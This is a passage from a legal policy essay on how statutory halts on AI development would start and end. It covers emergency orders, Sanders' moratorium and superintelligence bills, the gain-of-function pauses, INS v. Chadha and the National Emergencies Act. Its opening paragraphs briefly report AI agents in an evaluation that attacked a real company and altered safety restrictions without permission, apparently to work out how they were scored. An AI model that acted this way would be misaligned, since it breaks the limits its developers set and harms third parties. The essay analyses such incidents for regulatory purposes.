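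The Secretary would then have to classify the break-in as one of the four kinds of incident. Loss of control is the natural choice, but OpenAI could also dispute that. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI could argue that it had set the agents the goal of scoring well and that only their methods were unauthorized. This argument would probably fail, because the definition of loss of control includes altering safety restrictions without the developer's permission.

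Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find a risk of a much larger disaster, so the incident would be evidence of danger but would not itself trigger an order. Agents that attack a real company without human direction make such a risk easier to believe. The power covers internal use, so it would not matter that the model was being tested. But OpenAI could reply that containing the agents had removed the risk, and if the Secretary agreed, the order would have to end. Containment would not block the issuing of a Kill Switch Act order, which requires only that an incident "has occurred".

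| Date | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before July 11 | No order, because nothing has happened | Order possible if earlier tests showed a material risk |
| July 11–13, the attack | Trigger probably met, but the government does not know | Same risk as before, with evidence the government does not have |
| July 16, Hugging Face's disclosure | Investigation possible, but no known company to name in an order | No known developer or model to name in an order |
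| July 20, OpenAI's finding | Order possible once the Secretary learns of it | Provisional order possible once the Secretary learns of it |
| August 4 | OpenAI's deadline to report a covered incident | No effect |

Both Secretaries could probably have issued an order in late July, at least a week after the attack ended. Only the FRONTIER Act could have prevented the attack, and only if somebody had given the Secretary convincing test results beforehand. The August date in the table comes from the Kill Switch Act's reporting rule, which gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, a long wait for information that an emergency power depends on.

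### A moratorium that only Congress can end

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) on March 25, 2026. The bill would stop construction and upgrades of AI data centers, including any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Developers could still train models in existing data centers, so the halt would restrict AI development indirectly, by limiting the supply of computing power.

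The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* describes the halt as "of unspecified length". Section 3(b) of the bill keeps the halt in place until Congress has enacted laws that "ensure" a long list of results, including that the government approves AI products before release, that the economic gains of AI benefit workers, and that new data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change. One of these laws must also contain a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium".

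Whether the moratorium ends depends almost entirely on the second condition, the termination provision. The moratorium would continue if Congress passed every law on the list but left that provision out. A one-line law ending the moratorium would almost certainly work even if Congress ignored the list, because a later statute overrides an earlier one. The list is best understood as a statement of what Sanders wants in exchange for ending the moratorium. Relying on a termination provision also avoids litigation over whether a law really "ensures" that AI benefits workers.

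If ending the halt requires a new law, a minority of senators can keep it in place. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators could block a repeal. If the President vetoed the repeal, 34 would be enough. Lau and colleagues count a 56–44 Democratic majority in the next Senate. Even if every Democrat supported the halt, they would need four Republicans to pass it over a filibuster. If Republicans later won back the majority by the same margin, they would need four Democrats to repeal the halt, even if the original reason for it had disappeared.

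### A pause that lasts until a department has rules

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let the executive branch decide when its temporary pause ends. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. It would permanently ban superintelligence (broadly, AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity) and place a temporary pause on less powerful systems. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. A ban on modification needs an exception for repairs, because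 without one a company that found a dangerous flaw in a released model could not retrain it to remove the flaw.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, write in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the pause lasts until a new federal regulator is "up and running and has established clear rules and model review processes". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives a stricter first condition, that the new Department of Artificial Intelligence must be fully staffed.

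A pause that lasts until an agency is "fully staffed" could run years longer than one that lasts until the agency is "running". Large agencies nearly always have vacancies, so a President who wanted the pause to continue could leave some posts empty, and the Senate could prolong it by refusing to confirm nominees. A President who wanted the pause to end could hire quickly and publish minimal rules. It is also unclear what would happen if companies restarted under the new rules and a court then struck those rules down. A statute that ends a pause this way should specify which posts must be filled, which rules must be in force, and whether the pause resumes if a court sets the rules aside.

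Many systems might remain restricted even after the pause ended. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions. If the department read "deceive" broadly, the ban might cover many existing models.

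Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Both versions of the bill went to committee and face the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original sponsors, has called for a pause to top her party's agenda on "day 1".

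### The gain-of-function pauses

The United States has already tried a halt that lasts until the government writes rules. On October 17, 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories that summer, the White House paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the respiratory route. The White House also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy for the research. That condition is close to the exit condition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

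Researchers could still study naturally occurring strains, unless they expected their tests to make a virus more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said it had stopped 21 projects and that the NIH had later exempted ten of them. These exceptions probably made it easier for the government to let the pause last so long.

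The replacement policy took 38 months. A federal advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, 19 months into the pause. In January 2017, the White House issued guidance that let each agency lift the pause once it had adopted a suitable review procedure. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, adopted one on December 19, 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause that day. The last 11 months came after the White House had decided what a review should look like. The change of administration in January 2017 may explain part of that delay, but a long halt is quite likely to span a change of administration.

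In December 2017, the US government ended its pause on funding certain gain-of-function experiments because it had a procedure for deciding which ones to fund, although nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. An AI pause could likewise end with the technical safety problem unsolved if its exit condition requires only that rules be in place.

President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 5, 2025, used a similar design. It called for agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the White House science office completed a new oversight policy. The order gave the office 120 days, but the office missed the September 2, 2025 deadline. The order set no consequence for missing it, so the researchers whose work was suspended bore the burden of the delay. The words "at least" also allowed the suspension to continue after the policy was complete.

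These pauses applied to government grants, and the President could end them without Congress. An AI halt would affect companies with far more money and political influence than a few virology laboratories. That might make officials write the rules faster, but could also make them worse.

### Whether safety should come before the restart

Supporters of open-ended halts think a developer should have to show that its technology is safe before resuming work. The findings in S. 4214 cite a public statement, backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Under a fixed-term halt, developers can keep their staff and chips ready and wait for the term to expire. Supporters must then win a new political fight at each renewal, possibly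 against a well-funded industry. The safety research may also take longer than any term Congress sets in advance.

An open-ended halt gives a company a strong reason to do safety work quickly if the company can meet the exit condition itself, such as by fixing a flaw or passing a test. The incentive is much weaker under a condition like the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because a developer can't staff a federal department by doing safety research. "Broad scientific consensus" is somewhere in between, since researchers can contribute to it, but a statute would have to specify who decides when it exists.

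The cost of waiting for somebody else can be large. Take the earlier example, with its nineteen-to-one ratio of harms and its 5 percent threshold for certifying, and suppose that the halt in question lasts six months. If the halt instead lasts 38 months, like the first gain-of-function pause, and its cost grows in proportion, the threshold becomes

(38/6) / (38/6 + 19) = 25 percent.

An official who takes the length of the halt into account should certify a danger that has a 15 percent chance of being real under the six-month statute, but not under the open-ended one. An open-ended halt can therefore provide less protection, because a careful official will hesitate to start it. This calculation assumes that six months is enough to deal with the danger, or that someone will renew the halt if it is not. Supporters of open-ended halts doubt this assumption.

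The other objection is that whoever writes the rules controls the length of the halt. A deadline does not solve this if missing it merely prolongs the halt, as the 2025 order showed. Courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but they tend to be patient.

Congress could keep the burden of proof on developers and still limit the department's control by writing an interim safety standard into the statute. If the department had not issued rules within, say, 12 months, a developer could restart by showing that it met the interim standard. But Congress would have to write that standard without knowing what a good safety test for future models looks like. If the standard was too weak, a department that favored the industry could miss its deadline on purpose and let the standard become permanent.

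## INS v. Chadha and the ways Congress can still end a halt

Before 1983, Congress could have limited the open-ended order in the AI Kill Switch Act by adding a legislative veto, a clause letting both houses, or even one, cancel the order by resolution without the President's approval. Congress wrote 295 of these clauses into 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975. Louis Fisher's *The Legislative Veto* describes the bargain behind them, in which Congress handed over power on condition that it could control the resulting decisions without passing another law. The Supreme Court ended that arrangement in *INS v. Chadha*, a case about a student who had overstayed his visa.

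### Chadha's deportation

The U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born British passport holder who came to the United States to study in 1966 and whose visa expired in 1972. Immigration law let the Attorney General suspend the deportation of a person of good character who had lived in the country for seven years and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. In June 1974, an immigration judge acting for the Attorney General found that Chadha met this test. The law required a report to Congress, and either house then had until the end of its next session to cancel the suspension.

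The House took nearly all of that time. On December 16, 1975, three days before the session ended, it rejected six of the 340 suspensions its committee had reviewed, including Chadha's. Members had no printed text in front of them, held no debate and took no recorded vote. An immigration judge then ordered Chadha deported because of the House resolution. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) agreed with Chadha in court that the veto was unconstitutional.

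Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six Justices, relied on Article I of the Constitution, which requires both houses to pass a bill and present it to the President. Burger held that the House resolution had to meet the same requirements because it was legislative in purpose and effect. It changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, because Chadha lost his right to stay and the Attorney General had to deport him. Once Congress has delegated a decision, it must accept the results until it changes the law. Burger was willing to assume that the legislative veto was useful, but thought this irrelevant.

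A resolution ending an AI halt would fail the same test because it would restore developers' right to train and remove the Secretary's power to stop them. The reasoning also rules out a concurrent resolution that starts a halt or revives one the Secretary has rescinded.

### Powell, White and the two-house veto

Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but wanted a narrower ruling. He thought the House had acted as a court by deciding that a particular man failed a legal test, without giving him a lawyer or a hearing. He would have left open whether Congress could veto more general decisions. Under his approach, a resolution ending a halt for the whole industry might have survived, because it resembles a general rule. A House vote to reimpose an emergency order on one company that the Secretary had released would look much more like Chadha's case.

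Justice Byron White dissented. He noted that agencies routinely make binding rules without a vote in either house or a presidential signature, and argued that if Congress may delegate that much power, it may also keep a check on it. He also argued that the veto protected the status quo, because Chadha was deportable before the Attorney General acted and the House returned him to that position. Burger replied that Article I does not let Congress turn executive proposals into law by staying silent.

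White's point about the status quo fits an AI halt fairly well, because training is legal today, a halt would change that, and a resolution would change it back. But Chadha's suspension could become permanent only after Congress had a chance to object, whereas an emergency halt binds companies from the first day.

Requiring both houses to agree does not save a legislative veto. *Chadha* concerned a one-house veto, but 13 days later the U.S. Supreme Court summarily affirmed (that is, without full argument) two appeals court rulings against legislative vetoes, in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council* (1983) and its companion cases. One ruling concerned a one-house veto over natural gas pricing, and the other concerned a two-house veto over Federal Trade Commission rules. Congressional Research Service (1982) had reported that the appeals court was unanimous in both. The trade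 commission case matters more for a halt statute because that veto worked like a concurrent resolution. Both vetoes also applied to general rules for whole industries, so Powell's distinction no longer helps.

### The vote arithmetic

The form of the resolution matters mainly when Congress and the President disagree, because a President who wants a halt to end can normally have the Secretary rescind it. Suppose instead that the President wants the halt to continue, every member of Congress votes, and there are no ties.

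Under the old type of clause, 218 of the 435 representatives and 51 of the 100 senators could end the halt by concurrent resolution. A joint resolution can be vetoed, and overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. If the president vetoes the resolution, 146 representatives or 34 senators can therefore keep the halt in force.

If Congress must renew the halt by joint resolution to keep it from lapsing, the halt's supporters need a majority in both houses, and its opponents can end it with a majority in either one.

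| Clause | Votes that end the halt | Votes that keep it going |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concurrent resolution ends it (invalid since 1983) | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Joint resolution ends it | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |
| It lapses unless a joint resolution renews it | 218 representatives or 51 senators | 218 representatives and 51 senators |

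A renewal requirement therefore gives Congress more control over a continuing halt than the two-house veto did. It comes close to recreating the one-house veto struck down in Chadha, because either house can end the halt alone by declining to renew it. But under a one-house veto the executive decision stood if Congress did nothing, whereas a halt that needs renewal would end. This is a serious drawback if the danger is real, because the halt could end despite the support of all 100 senators, 217 of the 435 representatives and the President.

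Unless a special rule exempts the renewal vote from the filibuster, 41 senators could block renewal and so end a halt that the President and majorities of both houses supported. A President who opposed renewal could veto it, and supporters would then need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override the veto.

### What Congress can still write into the statute

*Chadha* left Congress several ways to limit a halt. Burger described time limits and reporting requirements as plainly lawful, and he quoted James Madison's prediction at the Constitutional Convention that in doubtful cases Congress would write laws requiring "renewal instead of repeal."

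#### Lapse and renewal

The halt can lapse without another vote because both houses and the President agreed to the time limit when they enacted the statute. Supporters of the halt must build a majority if they want to extend it.

Congress has to renew a halt by joint resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) classifies any clause that lets Congress, or part of it, stop an executive action by failing to approve it as a legislative veto. A clause that continues a halt only if both houses approve by concurrent resolution would probably be unconstitutional for that reason.

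Congress should also vote on the halt as a whole, through a single resolution covering every order in the activation. Voting case by case worked badly for deportations. Before 1940, Congress rescued deportable immigrants by passing a separate bill for each. Representative Martin Dies complained in 1937 that the House had spent over five hours on four such bills without finishing any. In 1948, Congress began requiring both houses to approve each suspension the Attorney General granted, and within a year the House Judiciary Committee called this unworkable. If each of the fifteen renewals in the earlier five-company example needed its own joint resolution, Congress would probably run out of time and let some orders lapse.

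#### Disapproval by joint resolution

A clause saying that Congress may end a halt by joint resolution gives Congress no new legal power, since it can always pass a law. The clause is useful only if it comes with a guaranteed vote. Opponents of the halt must still win a majority in both houses, or two-thirds of each if the President vetoes the resolution. Congress accepted this weaker position in 1985, when it replaced the concurrent resolution in the National Emergencies Act with a joint one.

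#### Report-and-wait periods

Under a report-and-wait clause, an official reports a decision to Congress, and the decision takes effect only after a set period, during which Congress can pass a law to stop it. The federal courts' procedural rules were subject to such a wait, and in 1973 Congress used it to block proposed rules of evidence, which it then revised. Justice White thought such clauses inadequate because Congress must still pass a law to stop the decision.

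A waiting period makes more sense before a renewal than before an emergency halt, where delay would defeat the purpose. If the Secretary had to report a planned renewal 30 days before the term ended, opponents would have that time to pass a joint resolution blocking it, though overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The statute could require the same notice before a rescission, so that developers could not restart the day after a Secretary changed his mind. Supporters of the halt would then have to pass a joint resolution to keep it in place, and they too would face a veto.

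These clauses often count only days when Congress is in session, so a long recess can stretch a 30-day wait into months. Calendar days are safer for a halt with a fixed term.

#### Expedited procedures

An expedited procedure might give a committee ten days to report a resolution, let any member call it up after that, and limit debate to a few hours. The same side would still have to pass the resolution, but it would need 51 votes in the Senate instead of 60. Overriding a veto would still take a two-thirds vote, because the Constitution sets that threshold.

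These procedures are safe under *Chadha* because they bind only Congress. But each house controls its own rules, so a majority that wants to avoid an awkward vote can usually find a way. The timing of the vote also matters. The House had about a year and a half to consider Chadha's case and voted in the last three days, on a text that members had not seen. A statute with a 90-day term could require the renewal vote by day 75, which would leave time for a veto and an attempted override.

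#### Funding limits

Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing or renewing a halt. This still requires a law, but opponents of the halt can attach the limit to a spending bill that the President needs. If the agency's funding expires each year, either house can also refuse to approve more.

Whether a spending ban ends a halt depends on whether the halt must be renewed. A ban on spending money on renewal findings would cause a FRONTIER Act order to lapse. An AI Kill Switch Act order needs no renewal, so it would remain in effect even if the government lacked the money to enforce it for a year. A cautious company would hesitate to restart if Congress could restore the money later.

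The 1978 law that deregulated the airlines contained an example of each kind. It promised monthly payments to airline workers who lost their jobs, subject to funding, and it required airlines to give laid-off workers priority in hiring. Congress never funded the payments, so they never began. The hiring duty applied directly to the airlines and needed no funding.

### If a court strikes down the termination clause

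A sponsor might still put a concurrent-resolution clause in a halt statute, as a gesture or in the hope that the Court will overrule Chadha. A halted company could then argue that the clause is void, that Congress would never have granted the halt power without it, and that the halt power is therefore invalid too. The dispute would be over severability, which is whether a court can remove the invalid part of a statute and keep the rest.

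The House and Senate made a similar argument against Chadha. They said that if the Court struck down their veto, the Attorney General would also lose the power to suspend deportations, and Chadha would have to leave anyway. The Court rejected this, mainly because the immigration statute contained a severability clause, which preserves the rest of a law if one part is invalid. The remaining procedure was also fully workable without the veto.

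A dispute over the 1978 airline law produced the fuller test. Either house could veto the Labor Department's rules under the program for laid-off workers, and 14 airlines argued that their duty to hire these workers should fall with the veto. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987). The Court gave little weight to whether the statute could function without its legislative veto, since almost any statute can. It asked whether Congress would have enacted the statute without the veto, considering how important the veto was to the original bargain and how much power Congress had delegated. The hiring duty survived because Congress had spelled it out in detail, leaving the Labor Secretary little to decide, and members had paid little attention to the veto.

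An AI halt power would do worse on both points, because it gives an official wide discretion over some very valuable companies and because a dispute over how to end a halt could easily decide whether the bill passes. The Court accepted that some delegations may be so broad or controversial that Congress would have refused them without strong oversight. White suspected that the delegation in the natural gas case was one of these, since the two houses had been deadlocked for months and the veto was central to their compromise.

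Still, a court would probably keep the halt power. *Chadha* and *Alaska Airlines* support that outcome, and a Justice Department brief describes a 1985 ruling that severed the veto in a federal pay law and left the pay power in place. This outcome may be the worse one for Congress, since the official would keep a power that some members voted for only because Congress could take it back, and Congress could now do so only with two-thirds of each house. If the court struck down the halt power too, the halt would end because of a drafting error, whatever the danger.

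A severability clause makes the first result more likely but does nothing about the missing check. A fallback clause supplies a replacement. It could read:

> Congress may end a halt by concurrent resolution. If a court holds the preceding sentence invalid, each halt ends 90 days after it begins or 30 days after that judgment becomes final, whichever is later, unless Congress extends it by joint resolution.

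Suppose a halt begins on day 0 and the judgment becomes final on day 200. The halt then ends on day 230 unless Congress extends it. The 30 days give Congress time to vote, and because the judgment must be final, a single trial judge cannot start that period while an appeal is pending. The clause also weakens the company's severability argument, because Congress has stated what it wanted if it could not have the veto. The Court applied such a fallback in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), after striking down part of a deficit-reduction law.

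It would be simpler to make the fallback the main rule and leave out the concurrent resolution. Congress would lose only the option of ending a halt mid-term by concurrent resolution, which it could use only if the Court overruled *Chadha*.

### The case for bringing back the legislative veto

Some scholars think the Court should overrule *Chadha*. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!*, written after the 2026 tariff decision, discusses Justice Neil Gorsuch's warning that Congress may find it almost impossible to retrieve a power from a President, because the President will veto the attempt. The 1977 emergency law behind the tariffs originally let Congress cut off the President's powers by concurrent resolution. If that clause had still been in force, congressional leaders could not have avoided voting on the tariffs by saying that a veto was certain.

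Postell (2026) argues that *Chadha* conflicts with the Court's reason for upholding broad delegations, which is that agencies are not legislating when they use them. If that is right, he argues, Congress is not legislating when it overturns their decisions, and the Court should either revive the nondelegation doctrine or reverse *Chadha*. His argument became stronger in 2025, when the Court again declined to tighten that doctrine in *Consumers' Research*. Tribe's *The Legislative Veto Decision* (1984) had already disputed the premise that the House's vote on Chadha was necessarily legislative, though Tribe thought the result might be defensible.

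*Back to Good* argues that some legislative vetoes could survive without the Court overruling any precedent. Writing after President Trump had twice vetoed resolutions to end his border emergency, Weitzman distinguishes legislative vetoes over regulation from "political" ones over matters such as emergency powers, and reads *Chadha* as forbidding only those over regulation. A veto over a halt carried out under an international agreement might count as political. But Weitzman concedes that the Court would probably reject his reading, and the trade commission case gives it little support because it concerned ordinary regulation.

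The political scientist Jessica Korn argued that Congress never needed the veto because it kept control of policy without it, although Legal Planet objects that she finished her research before the partisan change that followed the 1994 elections. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* argues instead that Congress failed to use the veto effectively when it had the power. That seems too harsh given White's figures. Congress rejected 23 of the 115 reorganization plans that Presidents submitted under veto clauses, and one house or the other disapproved 65 of several hundred proposed delays in spending.

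For an AI halt, the veto would matter most when the President's opponents control both houses but fall short of two-thirds, as Democrats will from January 2027. If the President's party holds either house, its leaders may not want to end the halt, and Legal Planet admits that a compliant Congress would not use the power. The vote on Chadha also suggests that a company that wanted its halt lifted could press for a quick resolution at the end of a session, when few members would know what they were voting on.

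A participant on the losing side of *Chadha* suggested, in an article published by the Cato Institute, that the legislative veto may have been most valuable as a temporary accommodation on new problems until the branches could agree on something more lasting. An AI halt is that sort of problem. A short term, renewable by joint resolution, can serve much the same purpose without requiring the Court to overrule *Chadha*.

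### Committee vetoes that survived

Congress continued to use legislative vetoes after *Chadha*, enacting more than 400 new ones between 1983 and 2005, according to Fisher's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (Congressional Research Service). Most required an agency to get a committee's approval. Other arrangements were informal and appeared in no statute. In the standard example, from Fisher's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (Congressional Research Service, 2005), an agency that wants to move money from one purpose to another within an account first asks the committees that oversee its budget. Committee vetoes persisted even though many Presidents before 1983 had denounced them while accepting vetoes by a full house.

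The arrangement lasts because the agency gets flexibility that Congress might otherwise deny it, and the committee can retaliate in next year's budget if the agency ignores its wishes. The Secretary of Commerce could make a similar promise to consult the budget committees before renewing a halt. That might work while the halt was a low priority for the White House. If the President cared more about the halt than about Commerce's budget, the promise would be worth little, because neither the committee nor a halted developer could enforce it in court.

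## The National Emergencies Act and renewal by the President

The National Emergencies Act is the best-known statute that lost its legislative veto after *Chadha* but kept the power Congress had meant the veto to check. When the President declares an emergency under the Act, he can use powers in other laws, such as the 1977 emergency law used for the 2025 tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) traces the Act to a Senate committee that set out to study how to end one emergency, declared by President Truman in 1950. The committee found that four were in force, including one over a 1970 postal strike. In 1976, Congress ended the old emergencies and wrote rules for new ones in response.

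### How the Act works

The President declares an emergency and names the statutory powers he intends to use. The Act does not define an emergency. Pildes (2019), in *The Supreme Court’s Contribution to the Confrontation Over Emergency Powers*, explains that Congress could leave the term undefined because the two houses could cancel any declaration they disagreed with, and because a definition written in advance might miss a new kind of emergency. *Chadha* removed that check but left the broad trigger in place. A halt statute should therefore have a trigger that Congress could accept even if a court struck out the termination clause.

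Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, an emergency lapses on the anniversary of its declaration unless, in the preceding 90 days, the President publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. The notice does not have to contain evidence or a new finding, and nobody has to approve it, so the President who declared the emergency can also keep it from lapsing.

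The Act also requires each house, every six months, to "meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that this would force members to confront emergencies periodically. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Frank Church, who had helped design the Act, met twice in 1980 to consider the Iran emergency. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such review until 2005. Congress now treats the review as an opportunity to vote, which the wording allows because members can consider a vote without holding one. A clause meant to force a decision on a halt should say that each house "shall vote" and give a date for the vote.

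An emergency can also end early, by presidential proclamation or by a resolution of Congress. The 1976 Act provided for a concurrent resolution, which Congress changed to a joint resolution in 1985. Under the original clause, Congress could end an emergency even if the President disagreed, so there would have been no impasse. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, was therefore wrong when he argued that it made little practical difference because Congress and the President would reach the same impasse either way.

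Under the National Emergencies Act, ending an emergency does not cancel penalties incurred while it was in force. This provision is worth copying into a halt statute. Without it, a company that secretly continued training during a halt might escape punishment if the halt ended before the government found out.

### The record since 1976

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. Its entries show 47 emergencies clearly still in force and seven whose status is unclear. The oldest dates from November 14, 1979, when President Carter blocked Iranian government property. The 47 were about 13 years old on average, and half were more than 11. Congress has ended one emergency, which concerned COVID-19.

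Some emergencies have outlasted the measures that justified them. President Bush declared one in 2003 to protect Iraqi oil revenue and other property. President Obama ended its substantive provisions in 2014 but kept the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026. Trump also declared 11 new emergencies in the first year or so of his second term, as many as President Biden declared in four years, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*.

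Congress has shown little desire to end most of these emergencies. In July 2023, the House voted on resolutions to end five of them, concerning the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria, and none got more than 30 votes. Most long-running emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, which few members want to lift. An AI halt would cost American companies a great deal of money, so they would lobby hard to end it. The 13-year average is therefore a poor forecast of how long a halt would last, though it does show that renewal takes little work when nobody influential objects.

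A few emergencies have lapsed because no President renewed them. The 2009 influenza emergency seems to have ended this way, as does a 2020 emergency over critical minerals. An emergency concerning Iran's oil industry, which President Clinton declared on March 15, 1995, may also have lapsed briefly. Obama renewed it early, on January 13, 2017, and Trump renewed it on March 12, 2018. The Brennan Center considers that it technically lapsed for the two months between the end of Obama's one-year extension and Trump's notice. But the Act counts from the anniversary of the declaration, so Trump's notice was arguably three days early. If an AI halt had the same ambiguity, a company might restart training during the supposed gap. The statute would prevent this dispute if it stated that each renewal runs from the end of the previous term, regardless of when the official signs it.

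### The border emergency of 2019

On February 15, 2019, Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Both houses voted twice to end it.

| Resolution | House | Senate | Vetoed | Attempt to override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 245–182, February 26 | 59–41, March 14 | March 15 | House, 248–181 |
| Second | 236–174, September 27 | 54–41, September 25 | October 15 | Senate, 53–36 |

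The first override attempt was 38 votes short of two-thirds of those voting, and the second was seven short. Under the original 1976 clause, the emergency would have ended in March 2019, after one month. It continued until President Biden ended it on his first day in office in January 2021, after 23 months. An override depends heavily on the President's own party. Twelve Republican senators voted for the first resolution, a lot by recent standards, but the Senate was still eight votes short of the 67 needed for an override when every senator votes.

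Pildes predicted in February 2019 that the dispute would move to the courts because Congress could no longer settle it. He found this odd because courts are usually reluctant to question a President's judgment on emergencies and national security. A halted AI company would likewise have to turn to courts reluctant to question the President if the statute left the trigger vague and gave Congress no realistic way to end the halt.

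The COVID-19 emergency ended differently because the President did not veto the resolution. The Senate had voted in March 2022 to end the emergency, by 48 to 47, and again in November, by 62 to 36, but the House did not act on either resolution. In 2023, after Republicans had taken control of the House, the House passed a new resolution by 229 to 197 and the Senate passed it by 68 to 23. Biden, who had already announced that he would end the emergency on May 11, signed it on April 10. This was the only successful use of the procedure in almost 50 years, and it shortened the emergency by a month.

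### Switching off the procedure

The Act has an expedited procedure for these votes. A committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution, and the full house must vote within three days after that. The other house then has the same time, so Congress should finish in 36 days if both houses agree on the text. If they disagree, a conference committee and a final vote can take about 12 more days. There is no expedited procedure for overriding a veto.

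Congress has rarely followed this timetable. Members introduced 16 resolutions between 2005 and early 2025, and the two houses considered each one under other arrangements or not at all. Either house can set the timetable aside, as with any expedited procedure and as the Act expressly states.

The House has suspended the expedited procedure under both parties. In February 2019, the Democratic majority brought up the first border resolution after four days, but the rule for that debate also suspended the procedure for any later resolution on the same emergency until the end of that Congress. In June 2021, Democrats suspended it for a resolution by Representative Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, to end the COVID-19 emergency. Gosar introduced an identical resolution two days later, and the House then suspended the procedure for every resolution on that emergency.

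In 2025, House Republicans blocked votes on ending emergencies by changing how days were counted. On March 11, the House adopted House Resolution 211, a rule for debating a spending bill. One section stated that no day for the rest of the 2025 session would count as a "calendar day" for resolutions to end the emergencies Trump had declared on February 1, which were the basis for his tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The 15 calendar days a committee had to report a resolution therefore never began to run. The House did the same in April for the emergency behind Trump's worldwide tariffs, and later extended the block into January 2026. Members could thus avoid a recorded vote on the tariffs by voting for a rule that was mostly about something else.

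The Senate was not bound by the House's rule, and it voted in April and October 2025 to end the Canada emergency. On February 10, 2026, three House Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat a further extension of the block, 217 to 214. The next day, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency. The vote was a defeat for the President, but it came a year after the declaration and fell far short of two-thirds. In June, the Brennan Center's list still showed COVID-19 as the only emergency Congress had ended.

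A halt statute cannot prevent either house from again declaring that a day does not count for its own procedures, but it can determine who benefits. Such a declaration cannot stop a halt from lapsing on day 90, because the statute sets that date. House leaders can protect a halt by blocking a vote if it continues by default, or end it the same way if it lapses by default. Lapse by default leaves companies less exposed to an indefinite halt, but it also lets a few leaders end a halt that most members support.

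A halt statute can at least fix some smaller problems in the 1976 procedure. The Act does not prescribe the text of a resolution or forbid amendments, so opponents can try to add unrelated language. This happened in 2019 under the War Powers Resolution, which has nearly the same procedure. The House added language about anti-Semitism to a measure withdrawing American forces from the war in Yemen, and the measure reportedly lost its right to expedited consideration in the Senate as a result. A halt statute should prescribe a one-sentence resolution and forbid amendments to it.

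The Senate seems to allow only one expedited resolution on each emergency in every six-month period. It had voted on the COVID-19 emergency in November 2022, so when another resolution reached it on February 2, 2023, the committee's 15 days could not begin until March 13. If a halt statute with 90-day terms copied this rule, Congress might be guaranteed a vote in only every other term.

### Learning Resources and general emergency language

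The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs nine days after the House vote. *Learning Resources* concerned two sets of tariffs. Trump had imposed the first in response to drug trafficking, with rates of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China. He had imposed the second in response to trade deficits, with rates of at least 10 percent on goods from every trading partner. The 1977 law allows the President to "regulate" imports during an emergency that arises mainly abroad, and the government argued that regulating imports includes taxing them.

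The Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. The law lists nine actions a President may take, including investigating, blocking, regulating and prohibiting transactions, but it does not mention tariffs or duties. The six Justices reasoned that Congress would have named such an extraordinary power if it had meant to grant it, as it does in other tariff laws. They also noted that the government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The power to regulate in this law also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

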